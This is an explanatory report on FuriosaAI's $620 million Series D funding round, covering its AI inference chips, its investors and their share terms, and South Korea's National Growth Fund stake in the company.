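# FuriosaAI's $620 million Series D at a $2.9 billion valuation

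## What FuriosaAI makes and what it raised in October 2026

FuriosaAI is a South Korean company that designs chips for running artificial intelligence models in data centres. On 28 October 2026 it announced that it had raised $620 million (820 billion won) in its Series D round. The round valued the company at about $2.9 billion, including the new cash. South Korea's National Growth Fund, a state and private fund for strategic industries, was the largest investor with $280 million. Existing shareholders, foreign investors and other Korean institutions supplied the rest.

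In its press release, which appears on Design & Reuse as *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*, the company said it would use the money to make more of its current chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), strengthen the chip's software, and speed up work on a third-generation chip. In July 2025, FuriosaAI said it had raised $246 million since its founding in 2017. This round raised about two and a half times that amount.

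### Training, inference and the chips that do the work

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with what the user types. During training, computers set the parameters by feeding the model enormous amounts of text, measuring how far off its predictions are, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating the process, often for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, which leaves the parameters unchanged. After paying to train a model, a developer pays for inference every time someone uses it, so the inference bill grows with the number of users and how much each of them asks for.

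Models read and write text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. They usually write one token at a time, and the chip runs the whole model on the text so far to produce each one, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes. Engineers therefore measure inference speed in tokens per second. Dividing that by the electrical power the chip draws gives its performance per watt, which is FuriosaAI's main selling point. Models that reason at length before answering, and agents that call other software, use many more tokens per reply. In *The Future of AI is Efficient Inference* (2025), FuriosaAI gave this as one reason it thought serving existing models had replaced training new ones as the most pressing hardware problem.

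Nearly all the arithmetic in a pass is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. A computer's ordinary processor does only a modest number of operations at once, whereas an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, has many small arithmetic units that work at the same time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images. Korean sources often call an accelerator that is not a GPU a neural processing unit (NPU). According to TechSpot, NPUs specialise in the matrix calculations of deep learning and use less power than GPUs during inference.

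Specialising a chip for one application can make it cheap but leaves it with few buyers, while a chip that suits many applications costs more to make. KED Global's *AI chip venture set to challenge Nvidia, Intel, Google* (2019) described FuriosaAI's aim as a low price without giving up that breadth. In an interview, TechRadar's *The AI data centers of 2036 won't be filled with GPUs*, chief executive June Paik compared AI with cryptocurrency mining. Mining algorithms are simple and do not change, so a fixed chip is enough, but AI models keep changing, and a chip designed today has to run models that nobody has invented yet. Much of the work of supporting new models falls to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, and Paik said that FuriosaAI employs more software engineers than hardware engineers.

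### Memory and factories

Fast arithmetic units are of little use if a chip's memory supplies data slowly. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters of one byte each, or 8 gigabytes in all. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read nearly all of them from memory. Memory that delivers 100 gigabytes a second therefore allows at most 12.5 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are, while 1,000 gigabytes a second allows at most 125. Operators get more out of each read by batching, which means applying the same parameters to many users' requests in one pass, but memory speed still matters a great deal.

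High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the industry's usual solution. Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack beside the processor, linking them with a very large number of short connections. RNGD uses a generation called HBM3, which FuriosaAI buys from the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Memory is scarce, and Micron, an American memory maker, expects the shortage to tighten into 2028 (Dina, 2026, *FuriosaAI Series D*).

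FuriosaAI is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs chips and pays a foundry to make them. Samsung's foundry made its first chip on a 14-nanometre process. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes RNGD on a newer 5-nanometre process, which fits more circuitry into the same area.

The first chip shows how much of a chip a young designer can buy from others. SEMIFIVE, a Korean firm that helps other companies turn designs into manufacturable chips, supplied a ready-made platform with a general-purpose processor, connections to the host computer and an interface to ordinary low-power memory. SEMIFIVE's customers can add their own NPU to that platform. The firm also offers packaging design and other services leading up to production.

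Outsourcing production spares FuriosaAI the cost of a factory, which runs to billions of dollars. In exchange, it has to compete for other companies' manufacturing capacity and memory, and it generally has to commit money to both well before its customers pay for finished cards. A chip designer can therefore run short of cash or chips even when it has plenty of orders.

### Why buyers want an alternative to Nvidia

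Nvidia's chips dominate AI data centres, and they are expensive. *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026), a report on an American start-up that also makes inference chips, links the search for alternatives to that expense and to the growth of inference work. Power use is another concern. Paik told TechRadar that RNGD draws 180 watts while GPUs need 600 or more, but this is a seller's comparison and doesn't account for how much work each chip does with that power. Paik has also argued that relying on a single supplier is itself a risk, since customers have little recourse if chips run short.

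### The company and its first chip

Three engineers who had worked at AMD, Qualcomm and Samsung founded the company in 2017, according to FuriosaAI (2024). Paik, who appears in some Korean reports as Baek Junho, had designed chips at AMD and Samsung. According to TechSpot's summary of a profile in *The Wall Street Journal*, the idea came after Paik tore his Achilles tendon in a company football match and spent months in bed, where he watched Stanford's online courses on artificial intelligence. Kim Han-joon, a colleague from Samsung, joined at the start and later became chief technology officer. The company is named after Furiosa, the heroine of the film *Mad Max: Fury Road*.

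FuriosaAI's seed investment came to just under $1 million and ran out quickly. Paik took out personal loans, and in 2019 the company withheld executives' salaries for some months to avoid accepting a lower valuation while it looked for new investors. KED Global described inference chips that November as still largely a research subject. Paik argued to sceptics that Intel's dominance in ordinary processors might be unbreakable, but that a newcomer in AI chips for data centres started level with Nvidia and Google.

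That first chip, Warboy, was for computer vision tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, reading printed text and sharpening images. It performs up to 64 trillion operations a second and has 32 megabytes of on-chip memory. According to FuriosaAI's documentation, most of the main image-recognition models of the time fit into that memory, so the chip could avoid the memory bottleneck. In September 2021 the company published results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how fast chips run standard models. *Korean startup FuriosaAI's Warboy overtakes Nvidia* (Seon, 2021) reported that Warboy ran about 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's T4 in image classification and object detection, and that the T4 cost two and a half to three times as much. This was a respectable result for a first chip, although the T4 was already three years old and far from Nvidia's fastest.

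Warboy's approach did not work for large language models. The 8-gigabyte model in the example above is small by current standards, yet it is 250 times the size of Warboy's on-chip memory. RNGD, the second chip, therefore has 48 gigabytes of HBM3 beside the processor and a new internal design.

Both chips came later than the company had planned. In 2021 FuriosaAI planned to release Warboy in the first half of 2022 and unveil its successor, RNGD, in the first half of 2023. Warboy reached mass production in the first quarter of 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *"See You in 10 Months"... Startup Challenges Nvidia*. RNGD made its public debut in August 2024. The company then expected broader availability in early 2025, but mass production began in January 2026. Such delays are common among chip start-ups, but they are a reason for caution about any dates the company gives for its third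 chip.

### What a Series D round and a valuation are

A start-up usually raises money in rounds, by creating new shares and selling them to investors. Asia Business Daily gives the usual order as seed funding, then Series A, B and C, with investors judging at each stage how far the business has matured. A Series D comes next. The letters are a convention with no legal force, and companies add rounds in between. FuriosaAI's previous round, in 2025, was a "Series C bridge", a smaller round that funds a company until its next full one.

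By a Series D, investors generally expect a product on the market and want to know whether it will sell in quantity. Yong Jung Park of NAVER Ventures, an arm of the Korean internet company NAVER and one of the investors, said FuriosaAI had proved its technology and now had to prove its business. Financial News (2026) described the investment as pre-IPO, the stage before a company first offers its shares to the public.

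Each round also sets a value for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is what the investors and the company agree the business is worth before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation is that figure plus the cash. For example, if a hypothetical start-up has 8 million shares and investors agree to price them at $10 each, its pre-money valuation is $80 million. If it then sells them 2 million new shares for $20 million, its post-money valuation is $100 million and the new investors own 20% of the company. A founder who held half of the old shares still has 4 million, but these now amount to 40% of the total.

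If all $620 million went into new FuriosaAI shares, a post-money valuation of $2.9 billion implies a pre-money valuation of about $2.28 billion and a combined stake of roughly 21% for the investors in the round. Mixing up the two measures can distort comparisons between rounds. WOWTALE (2025) reported that the company raised 170 billion won in 2025 at a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won, which makes the post-money valuation 1 trillion won, so either figure is correct for that round. Neither kind of valuation is a market price, because both are calculated by multiplying the price one group of investors agreed to pay for each new share by the number of shares in existence, including many that nobody has offered for sale.

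### Chronology

- 2017: Paik and his co-founders set up FuriosaAI in Seoul. NAVER, DSC Investment and KDB Capital provided the seed money.
- 2019: The company submitted results to the MLPerf inference benchmark, before it had a chip of its own.
- June 2021: NAVER announced that FuriosaAI had raised 80 billion won in a Series B round.
- September 2021: FuriosaAI published Warboy's MLPerf results.
- First quarter of 2023: Warboy entered mass production at Samsung's foundry.
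- 26 August 2024: FuriosaAI unveiled RNGD at Hot Chips, a chip designers' conference at Stanford University.
- First half of 2025: The company turned down an $800 million takeover offer from Meta, the owner of Facebook, as Verdict (2025) reported.
- July 2025: FuriosaAI closed its $125 million Series C bridge round at a valuation of $735 million. It had recently won LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, as a customer for RNGD.
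- 25 September 2025: FuriosaAI introduced a server built around RNGD cards.
- 27 January 2026: The company announced the start of RNGD's mass production and the arrival of the first 4,000 units from TSMC and the Taiwanese electronics maker ASUS, in a post that also appeared as StorageNewsletter's *RNGD Enters Mass Production* (2026).
- 2 April 2026: At FuriosaAI's first partner summit, Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, announced a cloud service that runs on RNGD, according to FuriosaAI's *RENEGADE 2026 Summit* (2026).
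- June 2026: Financial News reported the National Growth Fund's plan to invest 370 billion won directly in the company.
- 28 October 2026: FuriosaAI announced the completion of its $620 million Series D.

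## Who invested the $620 million and on what terms

FuriosaAI spent about nine months raising its Series D. The fundraising became public on 21 January 2026, when Bloomberg's *AI chip startup FuriosaAI plans 500 M round before IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted $300 million to $500 million. It had appointed the American bank Morgan Stanley and the Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities as joint advisers. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that FuriosaAI might list on a stock exchange as early as 2027. The company declined to comment.

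Advisers on a funding round look for investors and help negotiate the price, but they don't have to invest themselves. KoreaTechDesk, a news site that covers Korean start-ups, wrote a few days later that Morgan Stanley and Mirae Asset were leading the round, which would normally mean they were the main investors. Neither firm is among the investors FuriosaAI named in October. KoreaTechDesk put the target at up to 740 billion won and the expected valuation at around 3 trillion won.

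A FuriosaAI spokesperson said in January that most of the existing shareholders were financial investors, who buy shares for the return. The company was talking to strategic investors in the United States, Asia and the Middle East. Strategic investors are usually operating companies that hope the investment will also help their own business, for example by giving them a new product to sell.

### From the first approvals to the close

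By April the company had found Korean investors willing to put in about 400 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *"300 Billion to Be Injected"... National Growth Fund Poised for Direct Equity*. This mattered because the National Growth Fund commits money only after a company has lined up enough private capital. Financial sector sources expected the fund and the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB), already a FuriosaAI shareholder, to supply around 300 billion won, nearly half the total. The authorities said only that they had not yet settled the amount.

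Lee Eok-won, chairman of the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, also visited the company. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Okwon Visits FuriosaAI* quotes him as saying that AI needs "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. At the event, FuriosaAI spoke of raising several hundred billion won by issuing new shares.

On 28 May the fund's investment review committee approved a larger sum than the April sources had expected. Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI* gives the plan:

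- 370 billion won from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, the public part of the National Growth Fund
- 30 billion won from KDB
- 400 billion won from private investors, among them NAVER, Korea Investment Partners, KDB Capital, Woori Financial Group, Hanwha Asset Management and some foreign firms

The state fund contributed less than half of the 800 billion won, though some reports, such as Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*, credited it with the whole amount. The mistake is understandable, since an official at the Financial Services Commission also spoke of a direct investment of about 800 billion won.

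The price also seems to have settled early. In June the brokerage KB Securities estimated FuriosaAI's value at about 3 trillion won before the investment and 3.8 trillion won after it, according to Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'... National Growth Fund Bets 800 Billion* (2026). FuriosaAI announced the same post-money figure when it closed the round four months later.

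The final total was 820 billion won, only 20 billion won more than the plan that the committee approved in May. The Korean technology reporter 전 (2026) wrote in *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조* that the total was well above the original target. In dollars, $620 million is 24% more than the top of the range that Bloomberg reported in January, but about half of that excess comes from the exchange rate. KoreaTechDesk's figures imply about 1,480 won to the dollar in January, and FuriosaAI's announcement implies about 1,320. At the January rate, 820 billion won would have been roughly $554 million, or 11% above the top of the range.

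### The money by investor

The press release on Design & Reuse gives amounts for only some investors and groups of investors. The last row before the total is the $620 million minus the disclosed amounts.

| Investor or group | Amount | Share of the round | Members the company named |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | $280 million | 45% | |
| Existing shareholders | $125 million | 20% | KDB ($22 million), NAVER, DSC Investment, KDB Capital, Nextrans, Kakao Investment |
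| International investors | $110 million | 18% | Infinitum (the largest), Jericho Capital, Worldline Capital, Cisco Investments, NeoFort Holding, QUDA Capital Partners |
| UAMCO | $30 million | 5% | |
| Other new Korean investors | $75 million | 12% | Export-Import Bank of Korea, Hanwha Asset Management |
| Total | $620 million | 100% | |

The $75 million includes 20 billion won from the Export-Import Bank, a state-owned bank that mainly finances Korean exporters. TXF's *Kexim invests KRW20bn in FuriosaAI* (2026) converted this to $12.88 million in June, but at the October rate it is about $15 million, which leaves around $60 million. FuriosaAI described UAMCO as its largest new Korean investor after the National Growth Fund, so Hanwha Asset Management must have put in less than UAMCO's $30 million. Roughly half of the $60 million, and possibly much more, therefore came from Korean institutions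 that the press release does not name. Korea Investment Partners and Woori Financial Group were both in the May plan and are obvious candidates, but they may equally have dropped out.

Infinitum, the largest of the six named foreign investors, must have put in at least a sixth of their combined $110 million, or a little over $18 million. It may still have invested less than KDB, and the state fund invested two and a half times as much as all the foreign investors together.

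Korean private investors also got a smaller share of the round than the April reports implied. Of the 820 billion won, the state fund accounts for 370 billion, KDB for 30 billion, the Export-Import Bank for 20 billion and foreign investors for about 145 billion. That leaves about 255 billion won for other Korean investors, compared with the 400 billion won of domestic demand that Asia Business Daily had reported. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that investors lost interest. Statements of demand at that stage are rarely binding, and FuriosaAI may have cut some Korean allocations to make room for foreign firms it particularly wanted.

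### What each kind of investor brings

Infinitum, a US investment firm, had already backed Groq, a US start-up that makes a rival kind of inference chip. 전 credits Infinitum with leading a large investment in Groq, but the Dallas firm Disruptive led the best-known one, the $750 million financing that Groq (2025) announced. Groq listed Infinitum and Cisco among the existing backers who had continued their support. So at least two of FuriosaAI's new shareholders had studied a direct competitor closely enough to invest in it more than once, which makes their decision somewhat more informative than a generalist fund's.

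John Yetimoglu, Infinitum's chief investment officer, said that few companies manage to take an advanced AI chip from design to volume production. He cited FuriosaAI's deployments at Samsung SDS and the LG group as grounds for confidence. Investors' remarks in press releases are always favourable, but these indicate that Infinitum invested in FuriosaAI for its customers and working production as well as its design.

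Cisco Investments, the venture arm of the American networking equipment maker Cisco, comes closest to the strategic investor that FuriosaAI said in January it was looking for. Cisco already sells to the data centres that FuriosaAI wants to supply. But the announcement mentions no sales agreement between the two companies, and corporate venture arms often buy small stakes just to monitor a technology. Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital are American technology investors, and NeoFort Holding is based in Abu Dhabi. FuriosaAI therefore found money in all three regions it had named, though mostly from financial investors.

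QUDA Capital Partners, from Singapore, has a closer connection to the company. Its founder, Charlie Foo, ran Nvidia's Asia-Pacific enterprise business and earlier held a senior post at Mellanox, the networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020. He is now also principal advisor to FuriosaAI. From selling Nvidia's products to large companies in Asia, he knows who the buyers are and what they ask for, which is useful to a chip designer with few customers so far. However, because he was hardly an outsider, his firm's investment is weaker evidence of how outsiders see FuriosaAI.

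Existing shareholders contributed mainly money. 전 puts the amount at 170 billion won, as much as FuriosaAI raised in its entire 2025 bridge round, in which about 40 institutions took part, according to Asia Business Daily. DSC Investment, a Korean venture capital firm, has invested in every round since 2017. Nextrans and Kakao Investment, an arm of the Korean internet company Kakao, first invested in 2025, and both increased their commitments in this round. Kakao Investment's first stake was 3 billion won ($2.2 million), WOWTALE reported.

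Existing shareholders buying more is generally a good sign, because they have usually seen the accounts and dealt with the management for years. But they also have a reason to support a high price, since each new round revalues the shares they already hold. That is less of a worry here because new investors paid the same price, although the largest of them is a state fund with aims beyond profit.

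NAVER D2SF, a unit that backs very young companies, provided FuriosaAI's seed money in 2017. For the Series D, NAVER invested through NAVER Ventures, which works from Silicon Valley. Yong Jung Park, a general partner there, said his firm can help FuriosaAI most in North America. Most of FuriosaAI's announced customers are Korean, so introductions to American customers could matter more than the amount NAVER invested, which neither company has disclosed.

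UAMCO (United Asset Management Company) is a less likely investor in a chip company, because Korean banks set it up to buy bad loans. The Export-Import Bank is also a new shareholder, and until the summer the law would have made its investment very difficult. The bank could buy shares only in companies to which it had also given loans or guarantees, and a young company without steady income seldom qualifies for either. 문 (2026) explains in *수은, 퓨리오사AI에 200억 직접투자...첫 벤처기업 지분투자* that an amendment removed this condition on 24 June. The amendment also let the bank exceed its old limit of 15% of the voting shares when it invests directly in start-ups and small firms. Six days later, the bank announced the FuriosaAI purchase as its first direct investment in a start-up. It said it invested to support the government's AI policy, so the choice reflects national priorities as well as a view of the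 company's prospects.

### Redeemable convertible preferred shares

The Export-Import Bank bought redeemable convertible preferred shares, which Korean investors usually call RCPS. Each word describes a right:

- Preferred shares rank ahead of ordinary shares when a company pays dividends or, if it closes, divides up what is left.
- Convertible means that the holder can exchange them for ordinary shares.
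- Redeemable means that, during a set period or under set conditions, the holder can require the company to buy them back.

If the bank's 20 billion won bought shares at the announced post-money valuation of 3.8 trillion won, its stake is 20 ÷ 3,800, or about 0.53% of the company. The bank has not published its conversion or redemption terms, so this example assumes, for simplicity, that each preferred share converts into one ordinary share, that the bank can ask for its money back after three years with 5% annual interest, and that FuriosaAI issues no more shares in the meantime. After three years, the bank could either redeem its shares for 20 × 1.05³, or about 23.2 billion won, or convert them into ordinary shares worth 0.53% of the company's value at that time.

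| Value of FuriosaAI after three years | Worth of the stake if converted | Claim if redeemed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion won | 52.6 billion won | 23.2 billion won | Convert |
| 4 trillion won | 21.1 billion won | 23.2 billion won | Redeem |
| 1 trillion won | 5.3 billion won | 23.2 billion won | Redeem, if the company can pay |

In the first case the bank makes a profit of 32.6 billion won, the same as an ordinary shareholder who paid the same price. In the last case the ordinary shareholder loses almost three quarters of the money, while the bank, on paper, earns its interest. The bank is better off as an owner if the company is worth more than about 4.4 trillion won, and as something like a lender if it is worth less.

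The condition in the last row seriously limits the right to redeem. Korean company law lets a company redeem shares only out of profits that it could otherwise distribute to shareholders. A company with years of accumulated losses has no such profits, even if it has plenty of cash from its latest funding round. The KB Securities analyst whom Financial News quoted in June said FuriosaAI's revenue was still modest and it was still making losses. If the third chip failed and the company never became profitable, the right to redeem would probably be worth little, and the bank would have to rely on ranking ahead of ordinary shareholders for whatever was left. Redemption protects the holder best if the company earns steady profits but never grows enough to justify its valuation.

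Redemption can also strain the company. Having just raised 820 billion won, it can manage a 23.2 billion won claim. But if every investor in the round held shares on the terms in the example and redeemed together, the company would owe close to 950 billion won. Investors are also most likely to redeem when the company is doing badly.

### How much is public about the other investors' terms

Very little is known about the terms, but past practice strongly suggests that investors received redeemable convertible preferred shares (RCPS). Asia Business Daily reported in April that KDB, a major investor since the Series A round, had always used RCPS at FuriosaAI, and that other investors had done the same. The National Growth Fund also chose RCPS when it put 250 billion won into Rebellions, another Korean AI chip designer. It put a larger sum into FuriosaAI, so it would be surprising if it had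 accepted weaker protection there. The foreign investors' terms are harder to guess, but investors in the same round commonly buy the same class of share.

FuriosaAI's press release does not mention the class of share that the fund or anyone else bought, or any redemption date, interest rate, conversion ratio or board seats. The conversion ratio could matter a great deal, because contracts for RCPS often give the holder more ordinary shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price, for instance in a disappointing public offering. The extra shares would dilute the stakes of founders, employees and anyone else who holds ordinary stock.

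## South Korea's National Growth Fund and its stake in FuriosaAI

The National Growth Fund supplied 45% of FuriosaAI's Series D. It is a five-year programme to put 150 trillion won (about $114 billion at the October 2026 exchange rate) into industries that the South Korean government considers strategic, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, batteries, robotics and defence. Half of the money is to come from a public fund inside the state-owned Korea Development Bank (KDB), and half from banks, pension funds, companies and individual savers. The 370 billion won it invested in FuriosaAI came from the public half.

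### How the fund raises and spends its money

The public half of the National Growth Fund is the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund. The government announced it in March 2025, and the National Assembly created it on 27 August by amending the Korea Development Bank Act. The ruling and opposition parties jointly sponsored the bill. The plan then was for a total of more than 100 trillion won, including 50 trillion won of public money, according to Asia Business Daily's *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established*. Two weeks later President Lee Jae-myung raised the total to 150 trillion won, according to Financial News' *National Growth Fund 150 Trillion+α... Foundation for Korea's Future* (2025).

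The Advanced Strategic Industry Fund raises money by selling bonds. The state guarantees them, so buyers accept an interest rate close to that on government bonds. KDB contributes enough of its own money to cover the interest, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025).

KDB's contribution matters a good deal for an investment like FuriosaAI because shares in a loss-making company may pay nothing for years, while bondholders still expect interest. A company that borrows from the fund, by contrast, pays interest from the start. If the bonds carried 3% annual interest, for example, 370 billion won of bonds would cost 11.1 billion won a year, or 55.5 billion won over five years.

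The Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025), published on the day of the launch, 11 December, divides the 150 trillion won among four kinds of support:

| Kind of support | Five-year plan | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct equity | 15 trillion won | Buys shares in a company or a new venture |
| Indirect equity | 35 trillion won | Puts money into investment funds, whose managers choose the companies |
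| Infrastructure | 50 trillion won | Finances projects such as AI data centres and industrial complexes |
| Cheap loans | 50 trillion won | Lends at around 2% for large facilities and research |

Direct equity investment, which FuriosaAI received, is only a tenth of the plan but departs most from earlier Korean policy. Kim Ki-tae, the official who did much of the design work, explained why in Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund*. In earlier programmes, the government and KDB supplied seed money, and private asset managers raised the rest and picked the companies. The managers preferred quick, safe returns, and the average investment shrank to about 5 or 6 billion won. The fund's investment in FuriosaAI was more than 60 times that size.

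The regulator also made it easier for commercial banks to take part. Banks must hold capital against their investments, and the amount depends on a "risk weight" for each type of asset. Kim said the regulator cut the weight for qualifying policy funds from 400% to 100%. If a bank must hold capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted assets, a 10 billion won investment now ties up 1 billion won of capital instead of 4 billion. Participating financial institutions also face less liability if an investment goes wrong.

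Decisions go through an investment committee and a fund management committee. A separate strategy committee of public and private experts gives general advice but has no say over individual projects, and a secretariat at KDB does the administrative work. According to reports, the investment committee made the decision on FuriosaAI, and the fund management committee made an earlier one on Rebellions, FuriosaAI's Korean rival.

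### The decision of 28 May 2026

The committee approved an 800 billion won financing plan for FuriosaAI's whole round, which several headlines wrongly reported as state investment. *정부 'AI 국가대표' 키운다...국민성장펀드, 퓨리오사AI에 8000억 베팅* (최, 2026) gives the clearest account of the plan. Half of it, 400 billion won, was policy money from the fund and KDB, and the other half was private money still to be raised. The English version of the article lists the fund's 370 billion won separately from the 400 billion won of policy money, which would bring the total to 1.17 trillion won. The October announcement settled the question by again putting the fund's own investment at 370 billion won.

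FuriosaAI had raised about 340 billion won in total before the Series D, 최 reported, so the fund alone invested more than all the earlier investors combined.

The regulator justified the investment by FuriosaAI's stage of development. The company had started mass production in January but was not yet selling chips on a large scale, and the committee wanted to prevent a funding gap in between, according to Digital Today. Chip designers at this stage spend much more than they earn, and banks are reluctant to lend against chips that may not sell. An official also told Asia Business Daily that FuriosaAI could compete internationally in chip design.

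The funding gap is a reasonable argument for helping a company at this stage, but it isn't proof that the money had to come from the state. Other investors eventually supplied about 400 billion won, which suggests some private capital was available even then. The state's contribution roughly doubled what the company could spend, which probably matters most for the expensive third-generation chip.

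### How the Export-Import Bank came to buy shares

The Export-Import Bank's 20 billion won purchase required a change in the law, because the bank could previously buy shares only in companies it supported with loans or guarantees. An amendment to the bank's governing Act at the end of 2025 allowed other purchases. The decree setting out the details took effect on 24 June 2026 (류, 2026, *수출입은행, 벤처·중기 지분 15% 초과 취득…정책금융 투자기능 확대*).

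The decree removes that condition and the 15% limit on voting shares in start-ups and small firms. It also lets the bank invest in venture capital funds, with no limit on how much it contributes to any one fund. The 15% limit did not affect the FuriosaAI investment, because the bank's stake is about half a percent.

In exchange, the bank's expected return must at least match a benchmark that it sets itself, taking account of the risk and its own cost of funding. This rule constrains the bank little when it invests in a young chip company. If the bank believes that FuriosaAI has a 30% chance of becoming five times as valuable in three years and a 70% chance of becoming worthless, its expected return is 50%, or about 14% a year, which would satisfy most benchmarks. If the chance of success is 20% instead, the expected return is zero. Nobody can tell a 30% chance from a 20% chance with much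 confidence, so an investment committee that wants to buy can usually find assumptions that allow it.

Ryu also said it was difficult to balance the new investments and their risks against the bank's original work in export finance. The bank has kept investing. In August it agreed to put 20 billion won into a 112.5 billion won fund for defence and supply chain start-ups, and 7.5 billion won into AIRS Medical, a medical AI company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Eximbank Makes First Venture Capital Investment*. AIRS Medical suits an export bank well because it makes more than 90% of its sales abroad. FuriosaAI has so far announced mostly Korean customers, so the case for investing in it depends more on future exports.

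### How much of the round was state money

The National Growth Fund, KDB and the Export-Import Bank together invested 420 billion won of the 820 billion won round, or 51%. In dollars, they invested $280 million, $22 million and about $15 million respectively, or about $317 million of the $620 million.

Two other investors are harder to classify:

- KDB Capital is a subsidiary of KDB, which owns nearly all of it. Its money therefore belongs with the state's, even though the May plan listed it among the private investors. FuriosaAI has not disclosed how much it invested.
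- UAMCO, which put in $30 million, belongs to a group of Korean banks. Most of them are commercial, but KDB, the Export-Import Bank and the state-controlled Industrial Bank of Korea also own shares in it. Counting all of UAMCO's money as public would raise the state's share of the round to 56%, but that overstates it, because the state banks hold only a minority.

A fair estimate is therefore a little over half, up from 30% in the 2025 bridge round. For that round, which totaled 170 billion won, Asia Business Daily listed 30 billion from KDB, 10 billion from the Industrial Bank of Korea and 11 billion from two of its affiliates.

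The state's share of the company is much smaller than its share of the round. At a post-money valuation of 3.8 trillion won, the fund's 370 billion won buys 9.7% of FuriosaAI, and the 420 billion won buys 11%. The shares that state banks bought in 2025 were 5.1% of the company at the time. The new shares would have diluted that to about 4%, assuming the banks sold nothing and the company issued no other shares in between. State institutions therefore own at least about 15%, and somewhat more if KDB has kept its shares from earlier rounds.

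### What the state gets for its money

Neither FuriosaAI nor the regulator has announced a board seat, a veto, a promise to keep jobs or production in Korea, or any other special right for the fund. Companies did have to meet conditions to receive money from an earlier fund, a 40 trillion won bailout for industries hit by the pandemic (Financial Services Commission, *Revised Law Paves Way To Create Bailout Fund for Key Industries*, 2020). The National Assembly created that fund in 2020 by amending the same Act, and KDB also financed it with state-guaranteed bonds. The regulator listed no similar conditions in its statements on the launch of the National Growth Fund.

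Korean company law lets shareholders with at least 3% of a company, including the fund, inspect its accounts and call a shareholders' meeting. But the fund's 9.7% stake is too small to block a major decision alone, such as a merger, which needs two thirds of the votes cast. Contracts with investors in private companies usually add rights to receive information and approve certain decisions, and the fund probably asked for these as the largest investor in the round.

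It is also unknown how the fund would rank against other investors if FuriosaAI failed. In April the regulator said that public money would take a subordinated position in projects that are high-risk or need patient capital, absorbing losses before private money does. The Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) presents this as a way to attract private investors. FuriosaAI fits the description of such projects, but nobody has said whether the rule applies to it.

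The fund's rank among investors could make a large difference to what it recovers. If someone bought FuriosaAI for 410 billion won, only this round's investors had a claim on the money, and they all ranked equally, each would recover half of what they paid, and the fund would get 185 billion won. If the fund ranked last, the other investors would recover 91% of their 450 billion won and the fund would get nothing.

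### Rebellions, Upstage and the rest of the fund's approvals

FuriosaAI was the fund's third direct investment, after Rebellions, which also designs inference chips, and Upstage, which develops language models. Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won* reports that the Rebellions investment was approved on 26 March 2026 as part of "K-Nvidia", a government project to build up Korean AI chip companies. The Korea Times' *Gov't to inject $380.6 mil. into Korean AI startup Upstage* (2026) gave the amount approved for Upstage as 560 billion won.

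Comparing the headline figures for the three companies is misleading because only the Rebellions figure is the fund's own money. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) lists 560 billion won for Upstage, 250 billion for Rebellions and 800 billion for FuriosaAI. Only 100 billion won of Upstage's total came from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, according to Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment*. The total for Rebellions below comes from The Investor.

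| Company | Date of approval | Total raised or approved | From the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund | Fund's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | 26 March 2026 | 640 billion won | 250 billion won | 39% |
| Upstage | 30 April 2026 | 560 billion won | 100 billion won | 18% |
| FuriosaAI | 28 May 2026 | 820 billion won | 370 billion won | 45% |

On this basis FuriosaAI received the most public money of the three and depended on it most. The two chip deals are otherwise similar. KDB added 50 billion won to the Rebellions round, bringing policy money to 47% of the total. The main difference was in private funding. Mirae Asset, a Korean financial group, supplied 300 billion won to Rebellions alone, while FuriosaAI raised smaller sums from many investors.

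The state now also owns part of both FuriosaAI and its customer Upstage. Upstage uses FuriosaAI's RNGD chip for search summaries on the web portal Daum, 전 reported. The shared ownership isn't improper, but it makes Upstage's choice of chip somewhat weaker evidence of independent demand than a purchase by a company with no shareholder in common with FuriosaAI.

FuriosaAI's 370 billion won is about 1.3% of what the fund has approved this year. By late November, approvals had reached 28.3 trillion won, or 94.3% of the fund's 30 trillion won target for the year, according to 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*. The total counts approvals, much of it is loans, and it includes some money from private partners.

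AI is receiving a growing share of the fund's money. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Chairman visits Furiosa AI headquarters* (2026) reported that the fund approved about 2 trillion won for the sector between January and April, and by the end of November its support for AI companies had passed 8 trillion won. It plans to invest more than 10 trillion won in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). FuriosaAI could benefit again, either from another investment or from demand for chips at data centres the fund pays for.

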